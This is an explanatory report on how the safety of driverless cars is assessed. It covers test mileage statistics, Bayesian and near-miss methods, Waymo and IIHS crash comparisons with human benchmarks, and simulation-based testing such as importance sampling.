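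Even slight doubt about whether outcomes are independent can weaken the evidence from failure-free driving. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, modelled a system in which each outcome can affect the next. When the assessor was not certain of independence, the confidence that the evidence guaranteed rose at first with failure-free operation but eventually fell towards zero, because a very long clean run can also come from easy conditions that happened to persist.

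### Counting injuries and near misses

As the table shows, counting injuries instead of deaths would require far fewer miles, but a low injury rate would not prove a low death rate. A few million miles without an injury would rule out an injury rate above the human one. Human drivers cause about 71 reported injuries for each death, but a driverless car may have a different ratio. A car that avoided nearly all minor collisions but occasionally failed to brake for a pedestrian at 40 mph would cause few injuries, and a large share of them would be fatal. If one injury in 20 were fatal, a car with the human injury rate would cause 3.9 deaths per 100 million miles, more than three times the human rate. Injury counts are still useful, because injuries matter in themselves and a high rate is an early warning.

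Near misses are more common than crashes, and researchers can use them to estimate the crash rate without waiting for a crash. They record how many seconds the car was from each potential collision, fit a curve to the closest cases and extend it to zero seconds, when the car makes contact. Suppose a car comes within one second of a collision once per 1,000 miles and within 0.8 seconds once per 10,000 miles. If each further 0.2 seconds makes the event ten times rarer, the car should crash about once per 100 million miles.

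The estimate is very sensitive to the curve. If each step makes the event eight times rarer instead of ten, it becomes one crash per 33 million miles. Betschinske and colleagues describe earlier studies in which this method, known as extreme value analysis, gave results that agreed with traffic statistics and needed much less driving than counting crashes. But the results also depended strongly on how the researchers measured closeness.

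The method also assumes that crashes are extreme cases of the same process that produces near misses. This is reasonable when a car brakes slightly too late, but doubtful for perception failures, because a car may keep a generous distance from everything it detects and still hit an object it failed to detect.

### Adding prior evidence

Bayesian inference can take account of what engineers know about a car before it drives on public roads. The assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for different failure rates, and updates it as test results arrive. But when tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which nobody can justify in detail.

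Zhao and colleagues therefore use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor makes only a partial statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the death rate is no higher than ε". The method then searches all the priors that fit this statement for the one that gives the lowest final confidence in the claim. If the claim is that the death rate is no higher than p, and there have been no deaths, the worst prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above p. After n miles, the confidence is

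θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the car's death rate is no more than a hundredth of the human one, and wants 95% confidence that it is no worse than human. The worst prior has two possibilities: a 90% chance that the car is a hundred times as safe as human drivers, and a 10% chance that it is very slightly less safe. The car then drives 69 million miles without a death. The safe car would do this with a probability of 99.2%, and the other car with a probability of 47%. The updated confidence is

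(0.9 × 0.992)/(0.9 × 0.992 + 0.1 × 0.47) ≈ 95%

With a prior confidence of 90%, the assessor has reached the goal in a quarter of the 275 million miles. With a prior confidence of 10%, the same method requires 476 million miles. At 50% it requires 273 million, almost the same as the figure from the simple formula, and at 95% it requires none. The method thus shifts much of the burden of proof from the road test to the evidence behind θ.

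Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a simple safety system that engineers can verify and that would stop the car when the learned software fails. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a later extension of the method, also finds a substantial advantage if the design justifies strong expectations before road testing. Ninety per cent confidence that a car is a hundred times as safe as human drivers is a very strong expectation, and no crash record can yet confirm it.

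A single death would nearly eliminate the advantage. With the two possibilities above, a death just after 69 million miles would cut the assessor's confidence from 95% to 16%. The conservative method would cut it further, because a different prior becomes the worst case after a death. That prior puts the 90% on an almost perfect car. A death would be extremely unlikely with such a car, so it is overwhelming evidence against that possibility. With Zhao and colleagues' lower limit of one death per 10¹⁵ miles, the guaranteed confidence falls almost to zero. Restoring it to 95% would take about 1.6 billion miles in total, with no second death.

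### Ways to shorten the test

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten methods of reducing road testing, mainly for automatic emergency braking. They started from an example in ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a fault. The example uses the same formula for a clean record.

One way to reduce the test driving needed is to count errors, such as needless stops, instead of the crashes they cause. Suppose one needless stop in ten happens with a car close behind, and one in five of those ends in a rear-end crash. A limit on crashes then allows 50 times as many needless stops, and testers can check compliance with a fiftieth of the driving. But these fractions depend partly on the car, for example on how long it brakes, so an update can change them.

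Redundant sensors could reduce the amount of testing needed by much more. If two sensor channels each miss a hazard once in 10,000 encounters, and their misses are independent, both miss it once in 100 million. Testers can check each channel with about 30,000 encounters, whereas checking the pair directly would take 300 million. But if one in a hundred of the first channel's misses has a cause that also makes the second channel miss, both miss about one hazard in a million, a hundred times as often as if their misses were independent. An attacker can deliberately create such a cause, as in the experiment where two objects hid a vehicle from a camera, a lidar and a radar at the same time.

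Engineers can test a software update by running it on sensor data recorded during earlier drives. If they have validated the simulation, they need not repeat the road test after each change during development. The method does not carry over easily to a car with different sensors, and a recording cannot show how other drivers would have reacted if the new software had braked earlier.

Testers can also accept less confidence. Going from 99% to 67%, the level in the ISO 21448 example, cuts the required test distance to about a quarter, but an unsafe car then has a one-in-three chance of passing.

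All ten methods had substantial weaknesses, and none could fully replace road testing. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement. For Bayesian methods, they recommend a prior that favours no particular rate until engineers agree on how to turn expert knowledge into probabilities. Such a prior would lose most of the saving in the example above.

### Logs that do not record the type of failure

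Any saving also depends on what the car records. Salako and Muhammad considered a monitor that checks the planner's decisions and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly, which may cause false braking, or by allowing a dangerous action, which may mean missed braking. A coarse log counts these failures but doesn't record which kind each one was.

Whether a log records the type of each failure makes no difference until there is a failure, but after one it can matter a great deal. A sceptical assessor could have believed that a good monitor almost never misses a hazard and that its rare failures are nearly all false alarms. A missed hazard would then be strong evidence that the monitor is not a good one. If the log records only that a failure occurred, the assessor doesn't see this evidence and regains confidence too quickly.

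In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. An assessor who knows the type of error needs roughly 10 trillion more correct decisions to return to 95% confidence, about a thousand times as many as an assessor who relies on the coarse log. At ten decisions a second and 25 mph, 10 trillion decisions would take about 7 billion miles. If the assessor thinks it possible that a good monitor never makes one of the two errors, no amount of further driving is enough.

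To handle a coarse log, they calculate the confidence for every possible mix of errors and use the lowest. This avoids overstating confidence but does not shorten the test. They also assume that somebody has correctly labelled each decision as right or wrong, which is difficult after an intervention because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. They have not yet linked errors per decision to crashes per mile.

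### Why mileage does not limit the risk from an attacker

These methods all estimate how often a car fails in situations that arise by chance. In the sum λ = Σ P(s)·f(s), ordinary traffic determines each frequency P(s). An attacker can pick a scenario in which f(s) is high and make it happen.

Suppose a particular printed pattern always makes a car miss a stop sign, but the car would meet that pattern by accident only once in 10¹⁵ miles of ordinary traffic. The weakness adds almost nothing to λ. Over 275 million miles, the car has less than one chance in three million of meeting the pattern, so its record would almost certainly match that of an otherwise identical car without the weakness. Bayesian inference cannot distinguish the two cars either, because the record is almost equally likely for both. Ten times the mileage would make no practical difference. But if somebody puts the pattern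 up at a junction with a stop sign, the car will miss the sign every time.

Attacks add a·q deaths per mile, where a is the number of attacks per mile and q is the probability that an attack kills someone. If there were one attack per 10 million miles and one in ten were fatal, attacks would add one death per 100 million miles, almost as many as human drivers cause now. The value of q depends on the car and the method of attack, while a depends on people's motives, what equipment costs and what they have read. A fleet's clean record is evidence that a has been low, but a could rise within days if somebody published a method that worked.

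Insurers estimate the risk of burglary from past claims, even though burglars choose their targets. This works because burglaries are common, many burglars act independently and their methods change slowly. Vandalism of robotaxis with cones or fire may be similar enough for an operator to plan its staffing from past incidents. But there are no past incidents from which to estimate the risk of an attack on perception that nobody has yet tried on a street.

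Driving many miles can still expose some weaknesses that an attacker might use. For example, a fleet that passes thousands of fences has a good chance of revealing the depth errors that repeated patterns can cause. But no number of miles can show by itself that a car has no weaknesses an attacker could exploit.

Counting attempted attacks by skilled testers is more informative than counting miles. By the formula for a clean record, 300 independent failed attempts would rule out a success rate above 1%. That limit applies only to attackers who choose their methods as the testers did, so it does not cover an attacker with a better method. A proof that covers every input within stated limits does not depend on frequencies. Perception Simplex's obstacle checker has such a proof, though that proof does not cover attacks on the lidar.

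## Crash statistics of driverless fleets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to Waymo's safety page. That is close to 275 million miles, which would be enough to show that a fleet is no deadlier than human drivers if it drove them without a death. Other companies publish little or no mileage, so nearly everything known about the crash rates of driverless cars is about Waymo.

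### How researchers build a human benchmark

Researchers judge a driverless fleet by comparing its crash rate with a human crash rate, called a benchmark. They usually calculate the benchmark by dividing the crashes in police records by the miles people drove. A simple national average would be misleading, because robotaxis operate in parts of a few cities and their operators must report minor contacts that human drivers rarely report.

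In Waymo's main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used crash and mileage data for human drivers from the places where Waymo operates. They included only the types of vehicle and road that Waymo uses, which excluded motorways.

Risk also varies within a county. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. A robotaxi that does four-fifths of its driving downtown should be compared with 5.2, the human average weighted by where the robotaxi drives. Waymo's researchers weight the human rates this way.

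Waymo adjusts the human crash figures for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo divides the reported number by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer on those measures than they are.

A fleet's record counts each of its own cars that crashes, so it should be compared with the national rate of crashed vehicles, not the rate of crashes. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. An average fleet would seem to crash 78% too often if it were compared with the rate of crashes.

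### Fewer crashes at junctions, less change in rear-end crashes

Kusano and colleagues analyzed crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, and divided them into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer such crashes with a reported injury than the benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer with an airbag deployment (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or a single vehicle were also significantly less frequent than the benchmark. No type showed a statistically significant increase, though small increases in the rarer types could have gone undetected.

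In September 2026, Waymo extended the comparison to June of that year. Its safety page gives the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided for the main outcomes, and the crash counts can be calculated from these. For serious-injury crashes, a reduction of 55 crashes, or 94.82%, implies a benchmark of 55/0.9482 ≈ 58 crashes, compared with three for Waymo's cars.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
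|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury, single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |

Three is a small number, and chance alone could have made it one or seven. The standard way to allow for this is a Poisson interval. Its upper limit is the average m at which three or fewer crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

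e^(−m)(1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6) = 0.025, so m ≈ 8.8

The lower limit is 0.6 crashes, an average at which three or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. Compared with the 58 expected, the reduction is therefore between 85% and 99%. Chance and a bad benchmark could together explain the result only if the benchmark were more than six times too high.

The headline percentage has risen with each recent update, from 92% at 170 million miles, according to Waymo, to 94% at 220 million (Waymo, 2026). Between March and June 2026, Waymo's total of serious crashes stayed at three while the expected number grew from 50 to 58, so the latest rise does not show that the cars improved. The crash count could still increase, because Waymo relies on police reports to classify serious injuries and leaves a case as "unknown" until it obtains one.

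Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of the benchmark's. Needless braking should make such crashes more common, so it matters which car hit the other. In a separate analysis up to 2024, the insurance institute IIHS found that, in two-vehicle crashes serious enough to report to the police, Waymo's driverless cars hit the car in front twice and were hit from behind 13 times. They hit other cars at a rate 91% below the human rate and were hit at a rate 40% below it, though the uncertainty interval for the second figure just includes no difference.

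Needless braking has therefore not visibly raised Waymo's rear-end crash rate above that of human drivers. This is encouraging, but the cars drove these miles on ordinary streets, where a following driver has more time to stop than on a motorway. The figures also don't show how often the cars braked needlessly.

### Too few miles to settle the death rate

The American traffic death rate has been about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At those rates, human drivers covering Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have had crashes that killed three or four people. IIHS data for Waymo's cities, excluding motorways, show that human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about six over Waymo's distance. The second estimate is higher partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash.

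Waymo does not publish fatal crashes separately, and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its three serious crashes include any fatal ones, so there were between zero and three fatal crashes, unless a case is still unclassified. The conclusion depends heavily on the exact number. If six is the right expectation, a fleet with the human death rate would have three or fewer fatal crashes 15% of the time, but none only 0.2% of the time.

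Waymo's injury record offers some reassurance about deaths, because only 1.6% of its injury crashes were serious or fatal, compared with 5.7% in the benchmark.

### An independent count of the same fleet

The IIHS analysis, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, submitted to a journal), is based on the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA. The 1,692 reports for July 2021 to December 2024 included many duplicates and described only 977 incidents. The researchers kept 736 of these, excluding those that happened off public roads, with the automation off, or without a real crash, such as when a parking barrier struck the car.

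One analysis removed minor crashes from the driverless figures, whereas Waymo adds unreported crashes to the human ones. It kept a crash if the narrative suggested that a reasonable person would, or might, have told the police about it had the car carried no expensive sensors or company name. This left 159 crashes, or 22% of those reviewed. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles.

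Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (60% to 75%). Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as Waymo itself reported. Its overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that rate was based on only two Waymo crashes.

The result depends on which crashes the researchers judged reportable. Counting only the 25 driverless Waymo crashes they considered clearly reportable would raise the reduction to 88%. They argue that their count is conservative because the federal reports mention police involvement in only 68% of clearly reportable crashes and 42% of the "maybe" ones. But the reports also mention it in 16% of the crashes judged not reportable, a much larger group. In total, they mention police involvement in about 180 of the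 736 crashes, more than the 159 the researchers counted. If the researchers had wrongly excluded 16% of Waymo's minor driverless crashes, the corrected rate would be about 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate.

Estimates of the human crash rate in San Francisco vary widely. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark, from Teoh and colleagues, is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from location, because the IIHS figure is an average for the whole urban area, while Waymo's gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive. Waymo's approach seems fairer for a taxi fleet, but even in the least favourable comparison, its full injury rate of 0.67 is 47% below the IIHS benchmark.

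### Other companies and the gaps in federal data

Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because no federal rule requires companies to report mileage. For the other companies, they had only crash counts. Cruise had 50 crashes serious enough to report, Zoox had 10 and all other companies had 10 combined. These counts include crashes with a safety driver on board.

Cruise had 41 such crashes in driverless operation, and its cars had covered about five million miles by October 2023, when one of them dragged a pedestrian. If all those miles were driverless, the rate was roughly 8 crashes per million miles, five times Waymo's rate in San Francisco, where most of Cruise's crashes occurred. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), which used mileage reported to a California regulator, also found a higher rate for Cruise than for Waymo,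 but from only about 750,000 driverless Cruise miles. Waymo's record is therefore poor evidence about other companies' cars, even those with similar sensors on the same streets.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works around the missing mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types, which is possible for every company that files reports. If intersection crashes fall by a larger percentage than crashes overall, their share of the total falls. However, a company with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix, so this method cannot show whether a fleet is safe.

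The federal reports have other weaknesses as a measure of risk. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that they may be incomplete or unverified when first filed, and that some companies learn more than others about their crashes. Companies also redact some of the narrative text, and sometimes all of it. NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reports in June 2025, so counts before and after that date are not comparable.

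Raw crash totals are especially easy to misread because they don't account for mileage or severity. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports 797 federally recorded Waymo crashes in six months. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

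IIHS president David Harkey said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". His researchers want companies to report mileage by month and place, and want NHTSA to use the same injury scale as police. Both changes would take less work than having three people read every narrative.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo produced the most favourable figures itself, but it has published its method in peer-reviewed journals and lets anyone download the mileage, crash list and benchmark data. The IIHS study is a useful check on how Waymo classifies crashes, but it uses the company's own mileage and crash reports. Misreporting could account for an entire 82% reduction only if Waymo were overstating its mileage more than fivefold or hiding most of its injury crashes, and neither is plausible.

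The choice of human drivers for comparison is more debatable. Critics cited by Infobae say that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average car on the road mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Swiss Re, a reinsurer, worked with Waymo to test a version of this objection, using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. For property damage, the figures were 88% and 86%, so having a newer car explains little of the difference in either category.

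The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider it a legitimate measure of how people actually drive, but say that beating it does not make a car "safe". Nobody has good mileage data for sober, attentive drivers. If excluding impaired and distracted drivers halved the expected number of serious crashes to 29, Waymo's three crashes would still be a reduction of about 90%. Even so, a careful driver who takes a robotaxi would probably benefit less than the headline figure implies.

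A stronger objection is that Waymo's cars drive on easier roads. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that they drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Almost half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, although the speed limit was missing for nearly a quarter of the human drivers' crashes. Waymo's weighting by location should remove some of this bias but cannot match routes street by street. Other differences may make Waymo's record look worse. More of its crashes happened in the dark (41% against 27%), and crash rates are generally higher late at night, which the benchmark does not account for. The figures do not show how the cars would perform on motorways or in snow.

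Empty cars also lower the injury count. Nobody was on board in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that IIHS studied. Six of those 31 caused an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with passengers. If the rate had been the same for empty cars as for occupied ones, there would have been 29 such crashes instead of 21, and Waymo's advantage on this measure would have shrunk from 75% to about 65%. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployment have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

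The same reply does not cover remote help, because the crash rate reflects the cars and the remote staff together. Waymo says an independent audit found that its remote assistance follows industry best practice. For a passenger choosing a taxi today, the combined rate is what matters. That rate may not hold if the fleet grows faster than the staff, or if an event such as San Francisco's power cut overwhelms the staff.

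Waymo also pools data from every software version since it began driverless service, so years of good driving could mask the effect of a dangerous update. Its fleet is now large enough to partly check for this using a single quarter's data. Between March and June 2026, human drivers would have been expected to have about eight serious crashes over the same mileage, and Waymo recorded none. If no serious crashes were left out because they were unclassified, the newest software was also safer than human drivers over that quarter.

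### What a low average can hide

At the upper end of the Poisson interval, Waymo's cars have one serious crash per 31 million miles from all causes. The data therefore make it unlikely that the cars often meet a situation in which they seriously injure someone, but they provide little evidence about a situation that arises once in 100 million miles. Waymo's fleet drives more than four million miles a week, so it would encounter such a situation about twice a year, and a fleet ten times as large would do so every two or three weeks.

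Crash figures also omit many failures, such as when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance or passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. According to Infobae, Koopman argues that safety dashboards built on aggregate figures can work as public relations that play down edge cases and traffic jams.

Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its car, because police data do not list vehicles that nobody hit. This matters particularly for false braking, because the comparison would leave out a crash in which a robotaxi stopped for an obstacle that wasn't there and two cars behind it collided with each other. It would also leave out the same crash if a human driver had caused it, so the comparison is even-handed, but it cannot measure such harm for robotaxis or human drivers.

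Deliberate attacks would barely change the average. If somebody hid a pedestrian from one of Waymo's cars and the car seriously injured her, the fleet's count of serious crashes would rise from three to four, and the published reduction would fall from 95% to 93%.

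## Simulation, scenario tests and safety cases

A fleet has no crash record until its cars are on the road. Before that, a developer has to stage rare situations in simulation or on a closed track and decide whether the results justify releasing the car.

### Four ways to stage a rare event

The cheapest method is to replay recorded drives. The data is real, including the glare and the dirt on the lens, but other drivers cannot react to the new software, and the cameras still show the view from the original car's position. Some developers therefore rebuild the recorded street as a 3D model in which a simulated car can choose its own path. Waymo (2026) says the images from such reconstructions break down if the new path differs too much from the recorded one, because the cameras never captured what the new view should show.

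In a scripted scenario, an engineer writes the event. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, distinguish logical scenarios, which give a range for each quantity, from concrete scenarios, which fix every value. A logical scenario might have a pedestrian step out between 10 and 40 metres ahead. Scripts can cover any event someone thinks of, but nobody can run every version, because ten quantities with ten possible values each make ten billion concrete scenarios.

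A newer kind of simulator generates the sensor data. In February 2026 Waymo announced a "world model" based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large collection of videos to produce interactive scenes. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar points as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's actions, rearrange the road and traffic, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex.

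The driving scenes that Waymo simulates with Google DeepMind's Genie 3 include a flooded street. Two months after the company announced the simulator, one of its taxis detected flood water on a real road and drove on, so generating a scene does not guarantee that the car will respond correctly to it. Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluation with the announcement, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how closely the generated data matches what real sensors would record.

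Track tests use a real car with real sensors. For *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested a Tesla with Full Self-Driving at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. They used a dummy car and a dummy child on robotic platforms low enough for a car to drive over. The Tesla passed all ten cases, five with a vehicle turning left across its path and five with the child crossing the road outside a crosswalk. With so few cases, a car that failed a quarter of them on average would still pass all ten about 6% of the time.

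### Importance sampling

Simulated miles are cheaper than real ones, but if the simulated traffic is realistic, crashes are just as rare, so almost all the data comes from uneventful driving and contains little information about crashes. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) argues that this problem is different from the better-known curse of dimensionality, in which the number of possible situations grows rapidly with the number of variables. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) adds that the variance of the signal used to train a driving model grows exponentially with the rarity of dangerous events.

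Importance sampling deals with this by making dangerous behaviour more common in the simulator and then counting each crash as a fraction of one. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the simulator. After n runs, the estimated crash rate is

(1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ)·p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ended in a crash and 0 otherwise. If the simulator produces a situation 100 times too often, each crash in that situation counts as a hundredth of a crash.

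Suppose a tester simulates a junction 10,000 times, and another driver there can behave in one of three ways. The tester first estimates the probability p of each behaviour from recordings of traffic, then chooses simulation probabilities q that make the dangerous behaviours more frequent. After running the simulations, the tester weights each crash by p/q for the behaviour involved.

| The other driver | p | q | Runs | Crashes | Weight p/q | Weighted crashes |
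|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives normally | 0.989 | 0.2 | 2,000 | 0 | 4.945 | 0 |
| Cuts in sharply | 0.010 | 0.4 | 4,000 | 40 | 0.025 | 1 |
| Runs a red light | 0.001 | 0.4 | 4,000 | 800 | 0.0025 | 2 |

The car crashed 840 times, but the weighted total is three, so the estimate is three crashes per 10,000 encounters. The same number of runs in realistic traffic would give the same answer on average, but would produce only about three crashes, so the typical chance error would be 58%, compared with about 6% with importance sampling. Realistic traffic would need about a million runs to be as precise.

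The weights are accurate only if p is. Suppose the recordings came from a town where drivers seldom run red lights, and the true share where the car will operate is 0.003. The real crash rate is then seven per 10,000, but the estimate is still three, with the same small sampling error. More runs would reduce that error without correcting the estimate.

A missing situation is even harder to notice. Suppose one driver in 2,000 reverses towards the car and always causes a crash, raising the true rate to eight per 10,000. If the simulator never produces a reversing driver, the estimate remains three per 10,000. If it produces one in every 100,000 runs, each such crash has a weight of 50. About nine tests in ten would then include no reversing driver and give an estimate near three, while the tenth would give about 53. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many tests is correct,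 but a company that runs the test once will probably get a number that is much too low.

### Training traffic to be dangerous

In a full simulation, every nearby driver makes a decision several times a second, and the weight of a run is the product of p/q over all these decisions. If the tester altered many of them, the weights would vary so much that a few runs would dominate the estimate. The simulated traffic therefore has to behave normally nearly all the time and do something dangerous only when that could lead to a crash.

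Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to choose those moments. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because almost none of the training data involved a possible crash. The researchers removed the uneventful moments and joined the critical ones, so the network learned only from situations where a crash was possible. In one comparison, this removed 99.3% of the time steps.

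On a simulated two-lane highway, estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million runs of 400 metres with realistic traffic and about 91,000 with the trained traffic, roughly 2,100 times fewer. In other settings, the claimed speed-up reached 100,000 times. These figures count only test runs, not the work of training the traffic.

The trained traffic made crashes about 20,000 times as frequent but reduced the number of runs needed only 2,100-fold. Its crashes carried unequal weights, so it took about ten times as many to reach the same precision. Realistic traffic would have produced about 30 crashes in 190 million runs, while the trained traffic produced about 290 in 91,000.

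Feng and colleagues also tested the method on two tracks, a 4-kilometre highway and Mcity. A real Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove among virtual vehicles whose positions a computer sent to it, so it could collide with them repeatedly without damage. The trial showed that the method can work with a physical vehicle, whose brakes and steering respond imperfectly. But the speed-up is relative to the researchers' own model of realistic traffic. If that model is wrong about how people drive, the faster test's results will be wrong too.

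### A driving test for driverless cars

The same Michigan group has since proposed an independent examination based on this work. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines two tests, neither of which requires access to the car's software. A competency test, like a human driving test, checks predefined skills at several levels of difficulty. A longer test in simulated traffic uses importance sampling to estimate a crash rate.

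In simulation, Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills. It collided in 79% of runs where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk and in 71% of runs where an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane. When a vehicle cut in, Autoware never hit it but overreacted in 81% of runs, which could cause rear-end crashes on a real road.

Over about 3,500 laps of simulated traffic, the estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about a thousand times the human rate in Michigan. The human figure presumably leaves out unreported minor crashes, but they could explain only a small part of the gap. Importance sampling was hardly necessary here, since a few thousand miles of ordinary simulated traffic would be enough to expose a car that crashes every 330 miles. The method will be more useful for a car nearly as safe as a human driver.

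The simulation also exposed specific faults. In one case, Autoware stopped in a junction on a green light because its prediction software did not account for traffic signals and expected a car facing a red light to keep going. In another, Autoware got stuck in a roundabout when a vehicle entered at a particular position. Its developers fixed the roundabout fault after the researchers reported it.

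Liu and colleagues support the realism of their traffic by noting that simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in the Michigan records. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method adjusts how often simulated humans make errors to match crash statistics. The method also chooses dangerous moments by using a model of human driving in place of the tested car. If the car makes a mistake that no human would make, nothing in the method makes the simulator create the situation that triggers it more often than real traffic does.

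### Looking for failures or estimating their rate

Some developers only want to find failures. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (Awasthi, Imran and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that fits a statistical model to earlier results, uses it to predict which untried scenario is likely to be dangerous, then runs that scenario and updates the model. On a simulated two-lane highway, the program found the main groups of failures with 10 to 100 times fewer runs than trying every combination. Like the searches described earlier, it produces a list of failures, not a crash rate.

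*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) proposes estimating the probability that a measure such as time to collision falls below a safe threshold. It argues that nobody can prove a car's behaviour correct, because "correct" cannot be fully defined. For example, a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control lorry breaks a rule but may be right to do so.

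Zhao and colleagues show that neither scenario tests nor ordinary miles are always better at removing faults. Suppose a fault makes the car fail in one ordinary situation in 10,000, and testers can afford 1,000 tests. If they sample situations as they occur in traffic, they have a 10% chance of finding it. Alternatively, they can divide driving into 100 types of scenario and run ten tests of each. The outcome then depends on where the fault lies:

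- If the fault lies in a type that makes up 0.1% of driving, it causes a failure in 10% of that type's cases, and the ten tests have a 65% chance of finding it.
- If the fault lies in a type that makes up 20% of driving, it causes a failure in only 0.05% of cases, and the ten tests have a 0.5% chance of finding it.

Finding more faults does not necessarily make a car much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of IBM software in which more than 60% of faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years. Fixing those improves reliability less than fixing a few common ones. They also note that testing every category on a list does not measure the remaining risk, so it gives no principled reason to stop testing.

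Ranking faults by frequency makes sense for accidents but not for attacks, since an attacker can trigger a rare fault at will. A search for failures is therefore more useful than a crash rate for adversarial physical inputs, even though it does not measure how likely an attack is.

### Fair tests and inconsistent cars

A search can also produce failures that prove nothing about the car's safety. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) defines false rejection as failing a car for not escaping a situation that was beyond its brakes and steering. The opposite error, false acceptance, occurs when a test is too easy to distinguish a reckless car from a careful one, such as when the car reaches a green light at a speed that lets it drive through without having to react.

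Most test plans assume that a car that passes a hard test will pass easier versions of it. They also assume that a car that completes a manoeuvre would complete it if it started from any point along the way. Li and colleagues tested eight open driving systems, and most violated these assumptions. They conclude that nobody can currently obtain strong enough guarantees of the essential properties.

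This finding is a serious problem for the Michigan competency test, because the test's 95% confidence level depends on a pass being evidence about similar cases. Adversarial patterns are an extreme example of the same inconsistency.

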